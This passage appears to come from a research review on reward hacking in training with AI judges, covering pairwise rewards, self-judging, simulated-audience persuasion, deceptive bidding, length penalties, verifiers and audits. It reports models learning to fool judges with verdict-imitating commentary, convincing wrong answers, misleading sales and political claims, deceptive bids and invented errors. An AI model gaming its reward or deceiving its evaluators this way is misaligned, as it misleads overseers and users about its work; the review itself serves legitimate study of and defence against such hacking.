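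A better test of comparison keeps the judge fixed and changes only what it is shown. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from a model instead of humans. The reward came from a frozen model that was weaker than the trained policy, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

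In their baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether its final answer was right. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. Many of the policy's solutions came to include commentary that imitated a favourable verdict.

Kenton and colleagues then showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose the flaws in a wrong one. Instead, the policy hacked this pairwise reward faster than a baseline with the same number of judgements. The researchers conclude that comparison trains a policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on factors other than correctness.

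One reason to expect this is that many matches are between two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If a policy solves 65% of problems, at least 54% of matches between two of its solutions to the same problem are of this kind. Correctness cannot decide those matches, but one solution still wins, whereas a judge that marks solutions separately can give both the same mark. The result is only preliminary because this experiment had no held-out problems and the judge's question changed from whether an answer was correct to which solution was better.

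### Convincing answers without a tournament

A policy can also learn to persuade its judge without matches. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems and then accept or reject each of their own answers. Each training pair combined an accepted answer with a rejected one, and direct preference optimization made the accepted one more likely. This reward differs from a tournament's because the judge never saw two answers together.

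When a 4-billion-parameter model used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was much smaller when the model could reason at length. It was about 9 points for a model that was right 84% of the time. With another family of models, three of five runs showed the same inflation.

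The wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter, so length bias cannot explain the result. Using the same algorithm to reward correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate, so the inflation came from the judge's reward rather than from preference optimization in general.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts competed for the votes of a simulated audience. GPT-4o mini played the 20 audience members, each with a different personality. In the simpler of two training methods, the model learned to imitate the messages that won the majority vote, without a policy gradient. The table shows how this training changed the model's win rate against the untrained model and the share of its messages that GPT-4o identified as containing misleading or false claims.

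| Task and model | win rate | misleading or false claims, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

The second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. With this method, Qwen's win rate was 57.5% and its rate of false claims on social media rose to 4.8%, the 188.6% increase that El and Zou highlight.

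Such percentages can make small changes look large. Each test had 1,024 items, so Qwen's increase in sales from 0.9% to 1.4% is about five more misleading pitches, and Qwen gained almost no wins there. Of the six changes in the table, only Qwen's increase on social media is clearly larger than chance would produce. But the rate rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all five measures of harmful content, which suggests a general tendency.

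Here the style term covers invented details as well as form, since both can attract votes. Human readers might not correct this bias. In a separate test, people chose sales pitches from Llama after the second kind of training over the untrained model's pitches 56.2% of the time.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without changing any model's parameters. Models bid for contracts, a client chose between them based only on their claims, and each bidder then revised its written strategy. In a setting that allowed deception, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56% as its claims became more deceptive. Permission to deceive had not raised win rates much by itself, so the bidders needed feedback to learn which false claims worked.

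### Two reports of less hacking

Two projects found that pairwise rewards led to less hacking than single scores. *Writing-Zero* trained the same base model in two ways, once with a judge that compared answers and once with a model that scored each answer separately. The policy trained on comparisons wrote answers 31% shorter on average. It spent about 4% of its text praising and justifying its own work, compared with 22% for the policy trained on scores. Some of the score-trained policy's answers had also become gibberish.

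However, the two runs also used different training algorithms. People compared outputs only from two other models, which had started from a version already fine-tuned for writing. On 166 prompts, they preferred the model trained on comparisons 28 times and the one trained on scores 18 times, and called the rest ties. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the image-generation method Pref-GRPO, report that policies visibly hacked the reward when trained on scores for individual images. Under one scoring model, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. Under another, they became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. Training on win rates from a judge that compares images avoided both problems.

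To separate the effect of win rates from that of the judge, they also took scores from the scoring model that had led to the dark images, counted the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner, and trained on the resulting win rates. The images darkened much less, but the benchmark score rose by only 0.7 points, about an eighth of the gain with the comparing judge. The rest of that gain therefore came from the different judge.

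Wang and colleagues attribute the hacking to standardisation, which inflates tiny score differences, but they standardise win rates too. Converting scores into win rates keeps the images in the same order and limits the effect of any one extreme score. This may slow the drift towards dark images, but any preference for them in the scores will remain in the win rates.

### What differs between the studies

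| Work | Judge in the matches | Compared with | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | the policy itself | the untrained model | fables with known morals | slightly lower accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | a frozen, weaker model | the same judge, one solution at a time | correct final answers | faster hacking |
| *Writing-Zero* | a model trained to compare writing | a scoring model and another algorithm | a scorer trained on human preferences | less hacking |
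| Wang and colleagues | a model trained to compare images | several scoring models | detailed questions about each image | less hacking |

Both favourable results compare a judge trained for the task with a scoring model that the policy hacked badly. A scoring model's scores can keep rising as the text or images become more extreme, while a win rate cannot exceed 1. The single-solution reward in the mathematics experiment was a share of votes, so it was also capped. This difference could explain why comparison helped in two studies and not in the third, though no experiment has tested that explanation.

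The length of training also matters, because a pairwise reward that stays reliable for one run may fail in a longer one. The oversaturated images appeared only after many steps.

Of the four experiments, only the mathematics experiment used the same judge in both conditions and had known correct answers, but it was preliminary. It is enough to reject the claim that comparison protects against style exploits in general, although a comparing judge can still do better than a particular scoring model.

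### Length penalties

A length penalty is the simplest remedy. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtracted from each answer's reward a multiple of its distance from the group's average length, in standard deviations. This almost exactly cancelled the judge's preference for longer answers within groups, but the average answer still grew from 780 to 1,078 words.

If every answer doubles in length, the penalty doesn't change, because each answer stays the same number of standard deviations from the average. The growth must have had another source, and the researchers suggest the decisive style itself or the way the training loss averages over long answers. A penalty for exceeding a fixed limit would increase as the group's answers grew past that limit.

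Kenton and colleagues set fixed word limits in their main experiment, where a second player, the critic, argued against each solution. Without limits, the critic's texts grew longer and the critic won on almost all prompts. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. A length penalty also does nothing about other features, such as an emphatic tone.

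### Style control

Public leaderboards have a similar problem, because voters may favour long or neatly formatted answers. Chatbot Arena's style control adds measured features, such as length and the numbers of headings and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of i over j = s(i) – s(j) + β · (x(i) – x(j))

Here s is a language model's strength, x is a feature of its answer, and β is the feature's estimated effect. The leaderboard ranks models by s alone. AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates use the same idea.

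This does not transfer directly to a training group. A leaderboard can estimate β because each model gives many answers of different lengths. In a group, each response has its own strength and only one length. Any change in β can be offset by a change in the strengths, so even unlimited matches cannot separate the two.

Trainers could pool results across prompts, but that requires an assumption about how quality relates to length. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.5 to a response's strength through style alone, and responses that much longer are also better in quality by 0.4 on average. A simple regression would estimate the effect of length as 0.9, and subtracting all of it would remove the credit longer responses earned for quality.

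A more direct method is to rewrite a response in a different style without changing its content, then have the judge compare the two versions. Their quality cancels, leaving only the weighted difference in style. If the judge prefers the emphatic version 62% of the time, that difference is 0.49. The method depends on the rewrites preserving content, and it covers only the features someone thinks to test. A policy trained on the corrected reward could still exploit other features.

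### Separate judges and critics

Using a separate judge removes any preference a model has for its own style, but not the preferences that judges share. Suppose each judge's weight on a feature is a shared 0.5 plus an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging three judges reduces that standard deviation to about 0.29 but leaves the shared 0.5 unchanged.

Zhou found strong evidence that judges share weaknesses. Before training, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers. After the policy was trained against its own verdicts, they accepted 55%, or 65% on average over three runs. When the policy was instead trained directly against the three judges, they accepted 73% of its wrong answers on a smaller test set, up from 41%. A larger judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

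A critic can help a weak judge. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and the peak lasted much longer with the critic. Slower learning may explain part of that longer peak, because the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often reported errors that did not exist, and the judge accepted them.

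### Verifiers

If a program can check the answer, trainers can keep the judge's stylistic preferences out of the reward. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained on checked answers reached 77.3%, higher than the policies trained on either judged reward. Trainers can also combine a checker with a judge. Reasoning Arena sends a group of responses to its judge only when the answers are all right or all wrong. In such groups, however, style may account for much of the difference between responses.

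A judge can sometimes serve as the verifier. Zhou had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. The method depends on the judge's ability to solve the problems, and this judge could solve 93% of them. On programming problems, the method helped larger judges but made the smallest one less reliable.

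Checking a final answer does not check the reasoning behind it, and a story has no final answer to check. Other tasks can be partly checked, so a verifier can provide part of the reward. For example, a program can check whether a travel plan stays within budget, but someone still has to judge whether the trip would be enjoyable. A model can still raise that part of its reward by improving the plan's style instead of its quality.

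### Audits

An audit tests the policy against a standard that is not part of its reward. Zhou tested the policy against the correct answers, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy revealed the hacking. For open-ended tasks, trainers can include questions with known answers, as the fables do for moral judgement.

Audits can also take place before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested judges that compare one answer with a reference. They multiplied the rate at which the untrained policy produces a flawed pattern by the rate at which the judge accepts it and the number of responses in each training step. If 1% of 256 responses contain the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, about 1.5 responses per step earn an undeserved reward.

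In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first pattern in only 6 of those runs. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule in four further runs, and in three of them the policy exploited the next predicted pattern. Repairing flaws one at a time may therefore only shift the policy to another flaw.

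The researchers had to add the patterns through fine-tuning because the original policy almost never produced them, so the results do not show how often hacking occurs naturally. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a flawed response that was accepted was often the only one rewarded in its group. A tournament could probably be exploited on easy problems too, because it produces winners and losers even when every answer is right.

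Evaluations not used in training can also miss these problems. In the *Writing-Zero* experiments, the policy that sometimes wrote gibberish scored 8.87 on a public writing benchmark, the highest of all the models. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, three scorers not used in training rated the oversaturated images above those of the untrained model, but the score on the benchmark with detailed questions about each image fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Specific questions about content are therefore a better check than another overall rating of quality.

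Trainers who use an audit to choose among checkpoints should test the chosen one on fresh questions, because its high score is probably partly luck.
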